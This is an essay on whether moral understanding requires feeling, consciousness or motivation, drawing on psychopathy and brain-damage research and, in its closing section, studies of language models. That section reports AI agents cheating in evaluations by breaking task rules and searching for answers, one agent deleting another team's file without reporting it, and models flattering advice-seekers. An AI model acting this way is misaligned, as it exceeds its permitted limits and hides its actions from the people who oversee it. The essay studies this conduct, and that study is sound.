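Their own data give a reason to doubt this. When Anna only copied others, just 20% of participants said that she *herself thinks* it is wrong, compared with 49% for the Anna who lacks empathy. So many of those who said this of the unempathetic Anna were probably crediting her with more than inverted-commas judgements. About half of the participants seem to have found Brink's amoralist intelligible. Philosophers are similarly divided. In a survey of 102 specialists in metaethics (the study of what moral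 judgements are), 45 favoured internalism and 37 externalism.

The researchers thought people might say Anna understands because they wanted to blame her. In further versions, she tests a rifle by shooting either a hiker or a parked motorcycle when she could just as easily have aimed at a cactus. People were no more likely to say she understood it was wrong when she killed the hiker (58%) than when she damaged the motorcycle (62%). In another group, how much people blamed Anna for her choice of phone was almost unrelated to whether they said she understood. The researchers suggest instead that believing a claim implies endorsing it, while understanding it doesn't.

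That suggestion reverses the order philosophers usually assume. If understanding requires judgement, it should be harder to attribute than belief. The people in these studies may have been using "understands" to mean something closer to an external grasp of morality, since half of them were willing to apply it to a version of Anna who only follows other people's use of the word "wrong".

Participants in the studies also judged whether Anna understands *that* her choice is wrong, not whether she understands *why*. The stories about an indifferent Anna leave out what she thinks she should do. She might see no reason to act differently, like the hedge fund manager, or she might think she should choose the left phone but have no wish to. If Dishaw is right, only the first Anna fails to understand something she ought to, and participants could have pictured either one.

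## Whether moral understanding requires feeling or consciousness

D wants to give the 45 back but need not feel much about it. People pay bills and keep appointments with a clear motive and hardly any emotion. So even if moral understanding requires motivation, it might not require feeling.

Some philosophers think moral understanding requires feeling or consciousness. They would say that an assistant who can explain why keeping the money is wrong, and who decides to return it, may still miss something that an assistant who winces at the idea of keeping it understands.

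"Feeling" can mean an emotion, such as guilt or pity, or it can mean any experience. Philosophers call the capacity for experience phenomenal consciousness. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) describes it as the subjective feel of an experience, such as the way pain hurts. Nobody can feel guilty without being conscious, so a theory that makes guilt necessary for moral understanding makes consciousness necessary too. But a theory could require consciousness without requiring guilt, since a person can be conscious without ever feeling guilty.

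### What scientists who never eat can't know

Lenman imagines scientists from a species that never eats who can identify exactly which foods humans find delicious. However much they discover, Lenman says, we can know and understand that these foods are "yummy", and they can't. The scientists could tell a chef which sauce people will prefer, but they would have no idea what people enjoy about it.

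Lenman uses the example against externalism, not to show that moral understanding requires feeling. Anyone using it for that purpose would have to say what corresponds to the taste. In the shop, it might be unease at the thought of cheating the customer. But food is delicious because of the pleasure people get from eating it, whereas keeping the 45 is wrong because the customer made a mistake and never agreed to part with the money. If nobody felt uneasy about it, it would presumably still be wrong. Unlike the scientists, who lack the pleasure that makes food delicious, an assistant who has never felt uneasy could know everything that makes keeping the money wrong.

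Philosophers who define wrongness in terms of emotions would reject this contrast. Raffaele Rodogno, whose view Semler discusses, holds that people can use the concept of moral wrongness correctly only once they have learned when certain emotions are appropriate. But judging that anger is appropriate is different from being angry. A historian can conclude that peasants were right to be angry about a tax in 1380 without feeling angry about it. Rodogno therefore needs to show that nobody could learn when anger is appropriate without ever having felt it. He compares someone who has never felt anger to a blind person who can't grasp why colours affect people's moods. Semler answers that a blind person could learn from other people and from neuroscience which colours calm people, and why.

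Zagzebski (2003), in *Emotion and Moral Judgment*, ties judgement more closely to feeling. She argues that an emotion is a way of perceiving something under a "thick affective concept", whose cognitive and emotional sides are inseparable. To pity someone is to see them as pitiful, which a person can't do without feeling something. If she is right, an outsider who had never felt pity might learn to apply "pitiful" as accurately as Williams's anthropologist applies "chaste", but would never see anyone as pitiful. This is plausible for pity and contempt, but less so for the judgement that a customer is owed 45, which people seem able to make without feeling anything.

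### Callahan on full understanding

In *Moral Testimony: A Re-Conceived Understanding Explanation* (2018), Laura Callahan thinks that full moral understanding involves a person's emotions and motivation as well as Hills's six abilities. Like Hills, she wants to explain why it seems odd to accept a moral claim on someone's word.

Suppose Howell's app also explained its verdicts, and an assistant practised with it until she could handle every variation on the story of the 50 note. She would then have everything on Hills's list. But she might care no more about the customer's money than about the answer to a crossword clue, and Callahan would then say her understanding was incomplete.

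Slome (2021), in *Moral Testimony and Re-Conceived Understanding*, argues that Callahan hasn't shown that relying on testimony discourages people from seeking this fuller understanding. She also disputes Callahan's claim that such understanding is distinctly important in morality.

Both objections seem reasonable. Someone who accepts on a friend's word that factory farming is wrong might become more likely to visit a farm and be upset by it. Emotional engagement matters to understanding outside morality too. A patient who learns that he has a year to live may explain the diagnosis to his family weeks before it sinks in. If full understanding of anything important engages the emotions, emotional engagement can't explain why relying on testimony seems odder in morality than elsewhere.

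Slome objects to Callahan's explanation of what is wrong with moral testimony. These objections leave open whether full moral understanding includes feeling. The patient's case may even support Callahan, since people naturally say that the patient hasn't fully understood his situation.

But when a diagnosis sinks in, the patient's decisions change along with his feelings. He cancels next year's holiday, writes a will and stops worrying about his pension. If he did all this promptly but felt no dread, it is much less clear that he would lack understanding. Feeling usually comes with noticing what matters and using it to make decisions, so we can't tell from ordinary cases whether we credit people with understanding because of the feeling or because of what comes with it.

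### What moral experience might add

McGrath (2025), in *What (if anything) is Moral Experience?*, compares moral experience to seeing colours or tasting salt. You can learn that a shirt is blue from a text message, but seeing it gives you a privileged kind of access to its colour. McGrath suggests that feeling gives people similar access to what matters morally.

McGrath's example is Maria von Herbert, who corresponded with Kant and had studied his moral philosophy thoroughly. She told him that nothing attracted her and that she felt "a vast emptiness". McGrath compares her to Mary, the colour scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment, who has learned everything books can teach about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. McGrath thinks that Maria, who doesn't experience anything as mattering, lacks privileged access to moral value much as Mary lacks it to colour.

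McGrath points out that when Mary finally sees a tomato, its redness is part of what she sees, whereas it is controversial whether anyone's experience contains wrongness in the same way. McGrath therefore makes the more modest proposal that feeling assists ordinary perception. Suppose you see a frustrated parent hit a child in a car park and immediately judge that it was cruel. Feeling can draw your attention to the blow and help you get from how the scene looks to that judgement. McGrath cites evidence that children as young as 15 months react with surprise when something is normatively "off", and look longer at it.

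On this account, Maria's emptiness affects what she can know as well as how she feels, because morally important things don't catch her attention. But McGrath assumes in the example that Maria understands what morality requires and why, so it can't show that understanding why an act is wrong requires feeling. McGrath herself says that feeling helps moral perception but isn't essential to moral judgement, just as someone can know a shirt's colour without seeing it.

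James Hutton, whose work McGrath discusses, gives feeling a larger role. In one of his examples, Fred is a utilitarian who believes that slavery would be justified if it produced enough happiness. He watches *Roots*, a television drama about slavery, and changes his mind. Barney, who can't feel emotions, also watches it but doesn't change his mind. Hutton concludes that Fred's new belief rests on an emotional experience, and that moral experiences in general are emotions. McGrath objects to the last step. A reader of *The Scarlet Letter* learns that Hester's letter is red without seeing anything red, but we can't infer from this what colour experiences are.

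The example raises a different question for moral understanding, which is what Fred learned. He may have learned how much enslaved people suffered, or that slavery also wrongs people by treating them as property. He could explain either to Barney, who could learn it without emotion, though perhaps more slowly. If nothing Fred said could give Barney what Fred now has, there is a better case that Fred understands something only feeling could have taught him. But it would still be hard to say what he understands, and the case would fit equally well with the view that he simply cares more than he did.

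Feelings can also mislead. Someone brought up to find a minority disgusting may feel strongly that its members are doing something wrong. McGrath accepts this and compares such feelings to colour vision that systematically misrepresents colours but would still be colour vision. So vivid moral experience isn't sufficient for understanding, and people need another way to tell which feelings to trust.

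If feeling mainly directs attention, a system that noticed the same things by other means would not need feeling. Kilov and colleagues found that some models were worse than people at noticing what mattered, although the same models explained well why things mattered. We would expect this pattern from someone who lacked a sense of what matters, but ordinary limits on attention or training could also produce it.

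### Psychopathy and the rules of the playground

People with impaired feelings offer some evidence about whether moral understanding requires feeling. Psychologists usually measure psychopathy with Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist, which has 20 items covering traits such as lack of remorse, lack of empathy and impulsiveness, each scored from 0 to 2. If moral understanding depends on guilt and sympathy, people with high scores should have less of it.

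James Blair tested this in *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality* (1995) with a task that young children can do. Most children say that hitting another child would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it. Psychologists call hitting a moral transgression and talking a conventional one. Blair described examples of both kinds to 10 psychopathic men in British secure hospitals and 10 other patients there. He asked whether each act was wrong, how serious it was, why it was wrong, and whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it.

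Unlike the others, the psychopathic group didn't distinguish between hitting and rule-breaking. They treated rule-breaking like hitting, and said that talking in class would be wrong even with permission. Blair had expected the opposite, that they would treat hitting as mere rule-breaking. They were also less likely to mention the victim's welfare when explaining why an act was wrong.

Blair suggested that the men may have wanted to show that they had reformed. This would explain why they called everything wrong, but it also makes the result ambiguous. These answers would come from a patient who sees no moral difference between hitting and talking, but also from one who sees the difference and thinks his release depends on sounding strict. Blair argued that the second kind of patient would have answered more subtly if he had known how other people draw the distinction. This is a fair point,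 but 10 men is a small sample from which to infer it.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) changed the task in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* They asked 109 prisoners to sort acts by whether they would be wrong even without a rule against them, and told them how many acts belonged in each group, so calling everything seriously wrong no longer helped. Total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well prisoners did, but intelligence and some components of the psychopathy score did. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopathic people can't know what is morally wrong.

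The new task fixed one problem but introduced another, because a prisoner who knows how many acts other people consider moral wrongs can use A's skill to try to work out which acts they have in mind. The task also tests only how people classify acts, so it can't confirm or refute Blair's finding that psychopathic men rarely mentioned the victim's welfare. That finding is more relevant to whether they understand why hitting is wrong.

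*Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) used moral dilemmas instead. The study compared 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 people from the general population. Some dilemmas involved harming someone at a distance, such as by diverting a runaway trolley, and others involved harming someone directly, such as by pushing a man in front of it. All three groups judged direct harm less permissible, and their judgments did not differ significantly.

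Their title goes further than their evidence. They didn't measure whether anyone cared, and finding no difference between such small groups doesn't show that the groups are alike. With groups of 14 and 35 people, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large.

A meta-analysis can detect smaller differences than a single study because it combines the results of many. The meta-analysis *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2018) found that psychopathy had a correlation of only 0.16 with unusual moral decisions and 0.10 with weaker moral reasoning. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a correlation of 0.16 means that about 55% of the more psychopathic half of people will also be in the half who make more unusual moral decisions, compared with 50% if the two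 were unrelated.

Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths (2020) also reviewed the research on people with high Psychopathy Checklist scores, in *Are Psychopathy Checklist (PCL) Psychopaths Dangerous, Untreatable, and Without Conscience?* They found that the evidence did not support the popular picture of psychopaths as people without a conscience. So philosophers can no longer assume that psychopaths are a clear case of people who don't understand morality. Nor can they treat them as a clear case of understanding without feeling, because many people with high scores may feel more than the stereotype suggests.

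The studies make it unlikely that a marked lack of guilt or sympathy prevents people from learning which acts others count as wrong. Most of them provide little evidence about whether these people can explain why an act is wrong, apply that explanation to a new case, or use it in their own decisions.

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, takes the more pessimistic view of psychopaths, that they can talk about moral arguments and report what others think is right but have no moral convictions. She also cites evidence that people with psychopathic traits who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous, and suggests that a blunted sense of pain may make it harder to appreciate other people's pain. That may partly explain callousness, but someone who tolerates pain well still knows what pain is, so the evidence doesn't show what a being that had never felt pain could understand.

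Semler considers another explanation, based on the difference between cognitive empathy, which is the ability to work out what someone else is feeling, and affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. Elisa Aaltola argues that psychopaths have plenty of cognitive empathy but little affective empathy, and concludes that moral agency requires affective empathy. Semler replies that psychopaths may understand morality and choose to ignore it, or that their problem may be poor self-control and planning. The small correlations in the meta-analysis fit Semler's reply better than Aaltola's conclusion, but they don't rule out the possibility that psychopaths lack some moral understanding that tests of verdicts can't detect.

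### Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, helps connect emotion with decision-making. Some adults who suffer damage there keep their intelligence and memory but become irresponsible and indifferent to other people. In *Are Ethical Judgments Intrinsically Motivational?* (2003), Adina Roskies argues that these patients make real moral judgements without being motivated by them, and that internalism, the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate, is therefore false.

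Roskies combines two kinds of evidence. In interviews about moral dilemmas, patients with this kind of brain damage can reason normally. One well-studied man, known as EVR, ruined his marriage and his finances after his operation but did well on a standard test of moral reasoning. When five patients with this kind of damage looked at disturbing pictures, their skin didn't show the slight increase in sweating that usually accompanies emotion. Roskies takes the missing reaction as a sign that they lacked motivation.

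That inference is open to doubt, because sweating is at best an indirect sign of motivation. The patients also reacted when the researchers asked them to describe the pictures rather than just look at them, so their emotions had not disappeared entirely. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine also objected in 2008 that the tests use hypothetical situations, and so don't show what patients think about their own conduct when they have to act. EVR might be able to explain why keeping the 45 is wrong, yet never think of this behind the counter.

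If so, he would be more like Dishaw's hedge fund manager, who can explain why an act is wrong but doesn't use that knowledge when he decides what to do. That would be a gap in understanding on Dishaw's account but not on Hills's. It would also suggest that feeling helps people use what they know at the right time, even if they can recite it without feeling.

Later research found that the patients' moral verdicts weren't entirely normal either. Koenigs and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the Prefrontal Cortex Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgements*, tested six patients. Most of their judgements matched those of other people, but they were more likely to approve of directly harming one person to save several, for example by smothering a crying baby to stop soldiers from finding a group of villagers. In 2010, Liane Young and colleagues found that nine patients were unusually lenient about failed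 attempts to harm someone, such as by poisoning.

The second result seems more important for understanding. Many philosophers would approve of sacrificing one person in such dilemmas, so an unusual answer there need not be a mistake. A lenient view of someone who tried to poison a colleague is much harder to defend. The patients could tell what the poisoner intended but gave it too little weight. Other people may give intentions their proper weight partly because a murderous intention horrifies them.

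The age at which the damage happens may also matter. *Impairment of Social and Moral Behavior Related to Early Damage in Human Prefrontal Cortex* (Anderson and colleagues, 1999) describes two adults whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before they were 16 months old. They behaved badly, like patients who suffer such damage as adults, but unlike most of those patients, they also reasoned poorly about moral questions. Perhaps people need normal emotional reactions to learn morality in childhood but can keep what they have learned if they lose those reactions later. Two cases can't establish this, and early brain damage may disrupt learning in many ways.

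Even if children need feeling to learn morality, a language model might not. A child has a few years of scoldings, apologies and bedtime stories to learn from, and emotion helps the child pick out the important parts. A model learns from more moral discussion than anyone could read in a lifetime, and later from human ratings. The evidence from brain damage comes from humans, and every patient in these studies was conscious and could feel pain.

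### Véliz on beings that feel nothing

Philosophers have had to rely on imaginary cases to discuss beings with no conscious experience. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an exact physical copy of a person that behaves as the person would, crying at sad films for example, but has no experiences. Véliz imagines moral zombies, which behave as we do in moral matters, giving to charity or betraying their friends, but never feel pleasure, pain, sympathy or guilt. She thinks algorithms resemble moral zombies and that neither can be a moral agent.

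In one of Véliz's examples, a woman asks a moral zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves its foot. Véliz doubts that it has responded to the woman's reason, because it has no idea what hurting is like.

Véliz's conclusion is about moral agency, which includes being answerable for what one does. Semler likewise defends the possibility of moral agents that have no experiences. Only some of their premises also bear on moral understanding:

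| Premise | Does it bear on moral understanding? |
|---|---|
| Véliz: a being has to know pain from experience to understand what it means to inflict it | Yes |
| Véliz: a being that feels nothing can't value anything, so it can't act for moral reasons | Only if understanding requires valuing or motivation |
| Véliz: we can't really punish a being that feels nothing | No, this concerns accountability |
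| Semler: none of the six abilities on Hills's list requires consciousness | Yes, if Hills is right about understanding |
| Semler: a being without experiences could still want others to be well off | Only if understanding requires motivation |

Véliz also worries that if people treat algorithms as moral agents, the companies that build them will escape blame. This is a good reason to hold companies responsible, but it has no bearing on what their products understand. In *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, Madva (2019) disputes Neil Levy's claim that phenomenal consciousness is unnecessary for moral responsibility. Madva could be right about responsibility even if a being without experiences could understand why cheating is wrong.

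Some of Véliz's other premises no longer describe the systems people use. She says that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that programmers can only give it rules that stand in for moral reasons. For example, a robot with a rule against making people cry would fail to vaccinate children. But language models don't follow fixed rules of this kind, and they often change an answer when a user points out a relevant fact, though they may not do so for the right reasons.

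The premise about pain doesn't depend on how a system works. On Véliz's view, a being needs some experience of pleasure and pain, from which it can imagine kinds it hasn't felt. A man can sympathise with a woman in labour because he knows what pain is like in general.

### Whether a little experience is necessary

Semler asks why a little experience should make such a difference. Suppose Mel has often been sad but never depressed. If she tells a depressed friend that she knows what he is going through, he may reasonably disagree. To understand his situation, Mel has to listen to him and learn about depression, and her own sadness may even mislead her. Similarly, we understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we can't imagine what its suffering is like. Semler concludes that in these cases our own experience isn't what gives us understanding.

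These examples show that people can understand why an experience matters without having had exactly the same one. Semler acknowledges that they don't show moral understanding is possible without any experience, because Mel and everyone who worries about octopuses have felt something. Semler also admits that the possibility of moral understanding without consciousness remains partly speculative, since no known being has it. Still, Semler thinks Véliz's side has to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and how feeling the pain of a stubbed toe could supply what is missing.

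Semler also describes a zombie that has harmed someone. It can explain what it did and why this was wrong, and it offers the victim compensation. Semler sees no reason to deny that it is responsible just because it doesn't know what being harmed feels like. But the story can't settle whether the zombie understands, because the answer depends on how understanding is defined. The zombie can do everything we can, so it understands if understanding consists of abilities like those on Hills's list, but not if understanding also requires experience. People's reactions to the story will mostly depend on which view they already held.

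Pritchard's story of the boy and the fire chief suggests a better way for Véliz to answer Semler's challenge. The boy knows that faulty wiring caused the fire but can't understand how. Now suppose a being without feelings explains that it is wrong to step on someone's foot because it hurts. Asked why the pain matters, it can say what it has learned from us: people in pain want it to stop, will give up a lot to avoid it, and can't think about much else. But perhaps pain is bad mainly because of how it feels. If so, the being can identify the reason but can't understand what makes it a reason, much as the boy can't understand how the wiring caused the fire.

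Semler could reply that explanations have to end somewhere. A person who has felt pain can't say much more about why it is bad than "because it hurts". The answer may feel obvious to them, but that feeling isn't a further explanation. Semler argues, drawing on the philosopher Lidal Dror's work on oppression, that to treat people well we usually need to know whether they are hurt and how badly, not exactly what the hurt feels like.

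Even if Véliz is right about pain, her premise may not apply to every wrong. We can explain why keeping the 45 is wrong by pointing to a mistake and a lack of consent, and the customer may never find out or feel anything. A utilitarian would eventually trace the wrong back to someone's happiness or suffering. A follower of Kant would say that cheating the customer fails to respect her as a person who makes her own decisions, and that we can see this without knowing what anything feels like. So how much a being without feelings could understand depends partly on which moral theory is true.

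In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) focus on a part of morality where feeling seems less important. They argue that an AI system without sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, could in principle have what John Rawls called a sense of justice. They don't think current systems have one, or that future systems will acquire one unless developers design them to.

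### Concepts without sentience

Ryan Simonelli (2026) argues in *Sapience without Sentience* that a language model could have conceptual understanding in general, which he calls "sapience", without any conscious experience. His argument relies on inferentialism, the view that having a concept consists in mastering the role a word plays in reasoning. Someone who has the concept "scarlet", for example, can infer that a scarlet thing is red and that it isn't green. Simonelli thinks a system could in principle master such roles by training on text alone.

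The inferential role of "wrong" would include inferring that an act is wrong from the fact that it cheats someone, and withdrawing that conclusion after learning that the person agreed. These inferences are much like the abilities on Hills's list. An inferentialist could also include the step from "keeping the money is wrong" to "I should give it back", which Dishaw's hedge fund manager fails to take. Simonelli's approach is therefore compatible with a demanding account of moral understanding, as long as that account requires reasoning and not feeling.

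One objection is that words get their meaning from contact with the world, so a system that has only processed text can't know what it is talking about. This objection supports adding cameras and other sensors, but it doesn't show that understanding requires consciousness. A robot could detect injuries reliably without feeling anything, and a model could represent emotions without having them.

Véliz's objection is different, and more sensors would not answer it. She could accept that a model draws every correct inference about pain and still say that it doesn't know what pain is. Simonelli holds that a system that has mastered all these inferences has the concept of pain. Giving a model more moral cases can't settle this disagreement, because a system that had learned enough from people's descriptions of pain would give the same answers whether Véliz or Simonelli was right.

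## Whether language models act on the moral reasons they state

Suppose a shop lets a language model run its till, and the customer with poor sight pays with a 50 note. In conversation, most current models could easily explain why she should get 47 back. But a model that gives this explanation might still hand her 2 when it runs the till, as if she had paid with a 5.

Companies increasingly use models as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. Researchers can therefore compare a model's statements about what is right with its actions. They can do this without knowing whether the model feels anything, because they can observe both.

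### What could count as motivation

In a thin sense, a consideration motivates a system if the system has a stable disposition to act on it. The customer's mistake would motivate the model at the till if the model returned the 45 whenever a customer was mistaken and kept it as a tip when the customer knowingly gave it. The model would also have to do this despite irrelevant changes, such as a different greeting or a busier shop.

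Wanting something usually involves more than this. A person with a desire looks for new ways to satisfy it when the obvious one fails, and weighs it against other desires. If the customer has already left, for example, D might run after her, and might be disappointed not to catch her. Some philosophers think a desire must also involve feeling.

Semler defends something closer to the thin sense, in which a system needs some mechanism that drives it towards doing what is right, but the mechanism need not be conscious. Semler also requires the system to change its behaviour because of the moral reasons it recognises. A model could fail to do this even if it feels no temptation, because its training could have given it other goals that override its moral reasons. Semler compares such a model to a person with a severe addiction who can't resist the urge.

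In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) holds that an AI system would have an ethics of its own only if it had moral reasoning, moral reflection and the intention to do what is right. Lu argues that requiring this intention doesn't assume motivational internalism, because an intention is a plan-like commitment, which can exist without much motivation. A person can intend to keep a promise out of duty while hardly wanting to, or feel compassion for homeless people without planning to help them. An externalist could therefore accept that an AI system commits itself to an action on the basis of its moral judgement, even if the judgement alone doesn't motivate it. Lu takes no side between internalism and externalism.

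The argument works if "motivation" means a felt push or a desire. But in the thin sense, a standing commitment that determines what a system does is itself motivation, so an internalist could accept everything Lu describes and still count the system as motivated. We therefore have to say which sense we mean before asking whether a model's moral judgements motivate it. The experiments on models can provide evidence only about the thin sense.

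### The man who keeps the joke to himself

Lu denies that current models intend to do what is right, because their good behaviour comes from constraints their designers imposed. Semler makes a similar objection, comparing a chatbot to a man who keeps a sexist joke to himself only so that the women in the room will keep talking to him.

On this view, all of a chatbot's reasons are like his. A chatbot that refuses to write something racist may say that racism is wrong, but any reason it responds to has more to do with raters having ranked racist answers low. Semler doubts that better rewards would solve the problem. Even if developers could write a reward that captured morality perfectly, the system would still be pursuing the reward.

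This objection depends on confusing what shaped a disposition with what the disposition responds to now. Natural selection favoured parents who cared for their children because such parents left more descendants. But a father who runs into the road to save his daughter isn't trying to have more descendants, and he would do the same for an adopted child. Similarly, raters' approval may explain why a model came to refuse racist requests, even if the model responds to something else when it refuses one. Once a company has released a model, usually nobody is ranking its answers and adjusting its weights as it writes them.

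Lu's own comparison with board games supports this reply. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, people attributed its success to massive calculation and rules supplied by humans. When the program AlphaGo later beat the best Go players, professionals began studying its moves, and Lu thinks it is hard to deny that AlphaGo had some insight into the game. Its moves responded to the position on the board even though its designers gave it the goal of winning and trained it with rewards for doing so.

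In Semler's example, the man's reason is the wrong kind because he would tell the joke if the women left. Suppose instead that women's disapproval taught him twenty years ago not to tell such jokes, and that he now refuses to tell them even to men who would enjoy them. His reason may have become a moral one, although its origin is the same.

None of this shows that models do respond to moral reasons. Training on ratings could also produce a system that looks for signs of approval and adjusts its answers to suit. To find out which kind of system a particular model is, researchers need cases where approval and the moral reason point in different directions:

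| At the till | A model that seeks approval | A model that responds to the customer's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The manager praises honesty | Returns the 45 | Returns the 45 |
| The manager hints that the shop could use the money | Keeps the 45 | Returns the 45 |
| The customer knowingly leaves a tip, but the manager dislikes tipping | Returns the tip | Keeps the tip |

Some evidence supports Semler's suspicion. Lu cites research in which models often told people who asked for advice that they were in the right, instead of pointing out what they had done wrong. Like the man with the joke, these models seem to say what their audience wants to hear. But this is a fault in particular models, and the same tests could show that a later model doesn't have it.

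A system that isn't seeking approval can also respond to morally irrelevant features. Semler gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that steers around people as it would any other object, so its behaviour is considerate only by accident. Likewise, a model might refuse to help with blackmail because the request contains certain words, but help when the same threat is worded more politely.

### Whether models have beliefs and desires

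If Semler is right that existing AI systems have no mental states, good behaviour would not show that a model wants to do the right thing. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more open to the possibility that such systems have mental states. They say nearly every theory explains beliefs and desires through some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act, so they look for both.

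Goldstein and Levinstein's argument about representations relies partly on an experiment with Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on a board. Researchers trained a language model on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without telling it the rules or that there was a board. They then used a second program to read the state of the board from the model's internal activity, and it was wrong about a square only 1.7% of the time. The researchers also edited this activity as if a disc had changed colour, to check whether the model's next moves changed to match. Goldstein and Levinstein take results like these to show that a model can represent the world even though its training only rewards it for predicting text.

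Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that language models have dispositions to act. For a model to have desires, its outputs would need to be stable enough to be best explained as promoting some goal. They find that models' behaviour in games suggests this kind of goal-directed planning but doesn't establish it.

The evidence on morality is similarly mixed. In Libert and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded to the price of the expensive plan as if it had a fairly stable aim of protecting the confused customer, but rewording alone could reverse its choices. A goal that disappears when someone rewords the situation explains very little of the model's behaviour. Perhaps a model has something like a desire in some areas of its behaviour and not in others. Children's concern for fairness is also inconsistent, and few people conclude from this that children have no desires.

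### Lofty reasons for ordinary choices

The simplest way to compare words and choices is to ask a model for both. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, published in March 2026, does this with 13 models and six well-known dilemmas. In one of them, a man named Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that his dying wife needs. The researchers collected more than 600 responses and had another model sort them on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral development. People appeal to punishment and self-interest at stages 1 and 2, to social expectations and rules at stages 3 and 4, and to abstract principles such as universal rights at stages 5 and 6.

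The models gave reasons from the top two stages in 86% of responses. By the paper's estimate, people do so about 20% of the time, and about half of their reasoning is at stage 4. Even a model with 8 billion parameters mostly gave reasons from the top two stages, and asking models to play a moral philosopher made no significant difference.

The researchers also compared the stage of each justification with the stage the chosen action seemed to reflect. The association was 0.61 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), so most models' reasons and choices were broadly aligned. But some models regularly gave justifications from stages 5 and 6 for choices that looked more like stages 3 and 4. The gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in two large models trained to reason at length. The paper describes models as "moral ventriloquists" that have learned how mature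 moral reasoning sounds.

It is difficult to assign a stage to a choice, because people can make the same choice for reasons from different stages. Kohlberg therefore classified people by their reasons. One person may think Heinz should obey the law because society would fall apart if people broke its rules, which is a stage 4 reason. Another may think he should obey because citizens owe respect to laws they have agreed on fairly, which is closer to stage 5. If a model gives the second reason and advises Heinz not to steal, its advice is consistent with its reason, even if obeying the law looks like a stage 4 choice. A model would be more clearly inconsistent if it argued that a life matters more than property and then advised Heinz to let his wife die.

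The high scores may also arise because developers reward models for talking about rights and dignity, and Kohlberg describes the top stages in roughly those terms. The paper acknowledges this possibility, but also notes that behaviour alone can't prove that the rhetoric is empty.

Sarah Hubbard, David Kidd and Andrei Stupu looked for a different mismatch, between the difficulty models report and the choices they make. They gave versions of Claude, GPT, Llama and DeepSeek a range of dilemmas, including "tragic trade-offs", where either option sacrifices something morally important. The models reported that these were difficult, but in nearly 87% of the trials all four chose the same option, according to the Harvard Ash Center's *AI models appear to recognize moral complexity — then ignore it*. They consistently put workers' safety ahead of goals such as protecting the environment. In earlier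 research, people split roughly evenly on similar choices. The paper is called "Crocodile Tears" because the researchers think the models perform an anguish that doesn't affect their decisions.

The uniform choices are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Suppose a judge thinks the case for workers' safety is only slightly stronger, by 51 to 49. She will find the decision hard but still make it the same way every time. And a group may split evenly because its members hold firm but opposite views, not because anyone chose at random.

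We could learn more by varying the amount of environmental harm. If a model treats a decision as close, slightly more harm should change its choice. If it still chooses workers' safety when the harm is ten times as great, its report of difficulty was either false or about something else. Until someone tries this, the study mainly shows that the four models share a priority that their expressions of doubt don't reveal. This still matters to a user who takes the doubt to mean that the model might have advised the opposite.

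### What models say about cheating and how often they cheat

In both studies, the models' choices, like their stated reasons, were only text. Agents give better evidence because moral considerations can come up while they are working on another task. Semler thinks a system that responds to moral reasons has to notice them whatever its task is, as people generally do when they are awake. A shop assistant who can discuss honesty in a seminar but never thinks of it at the till would not meet this requirement.

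The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, studied whether AI agents cheat in tests of hacking skill. The agent has to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system, and it may attack only certain targets. AISI counted an agent as cheating if it broke the rules or went outside the limits of the task, for example by searching the internet for the solution. Every model AISI examined for cheating sometimes tried it. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% of 475 runs for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7.

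AISI also asked the models about their behaviour afterwards. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that they described their attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI accepts that a model that breaks a rule and then calls the action acceptable may have misunderstood what the rules allowed. Such a model would not be hypocritical, because its words and actions would agree.

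When a model does call its action wrong, there are at least two explanations. It may have known the action was wrong when it acted, or it may not have considered the rule until it was asked. In the second case, it would resemble the patients with brain damage who can reason well about morality in an interview but perhaps don't think of it when they act. AISI found that models often didn't discuss the cheating in their written reasoning, which fits the second explanation.

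In the most telling cases, a model explicitly considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. The model had noticed the relevant consideration but failed to act on it. Dishaw's hedge fund manager has the same problem. AISI also found cases in which a model reasoned similarly and held back.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security and safety, published cheating rates for more ordinary tasks in December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one of them. An agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. These are some of the results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, together with the rate that Faisal gives for Gemini 3.8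 Flash:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

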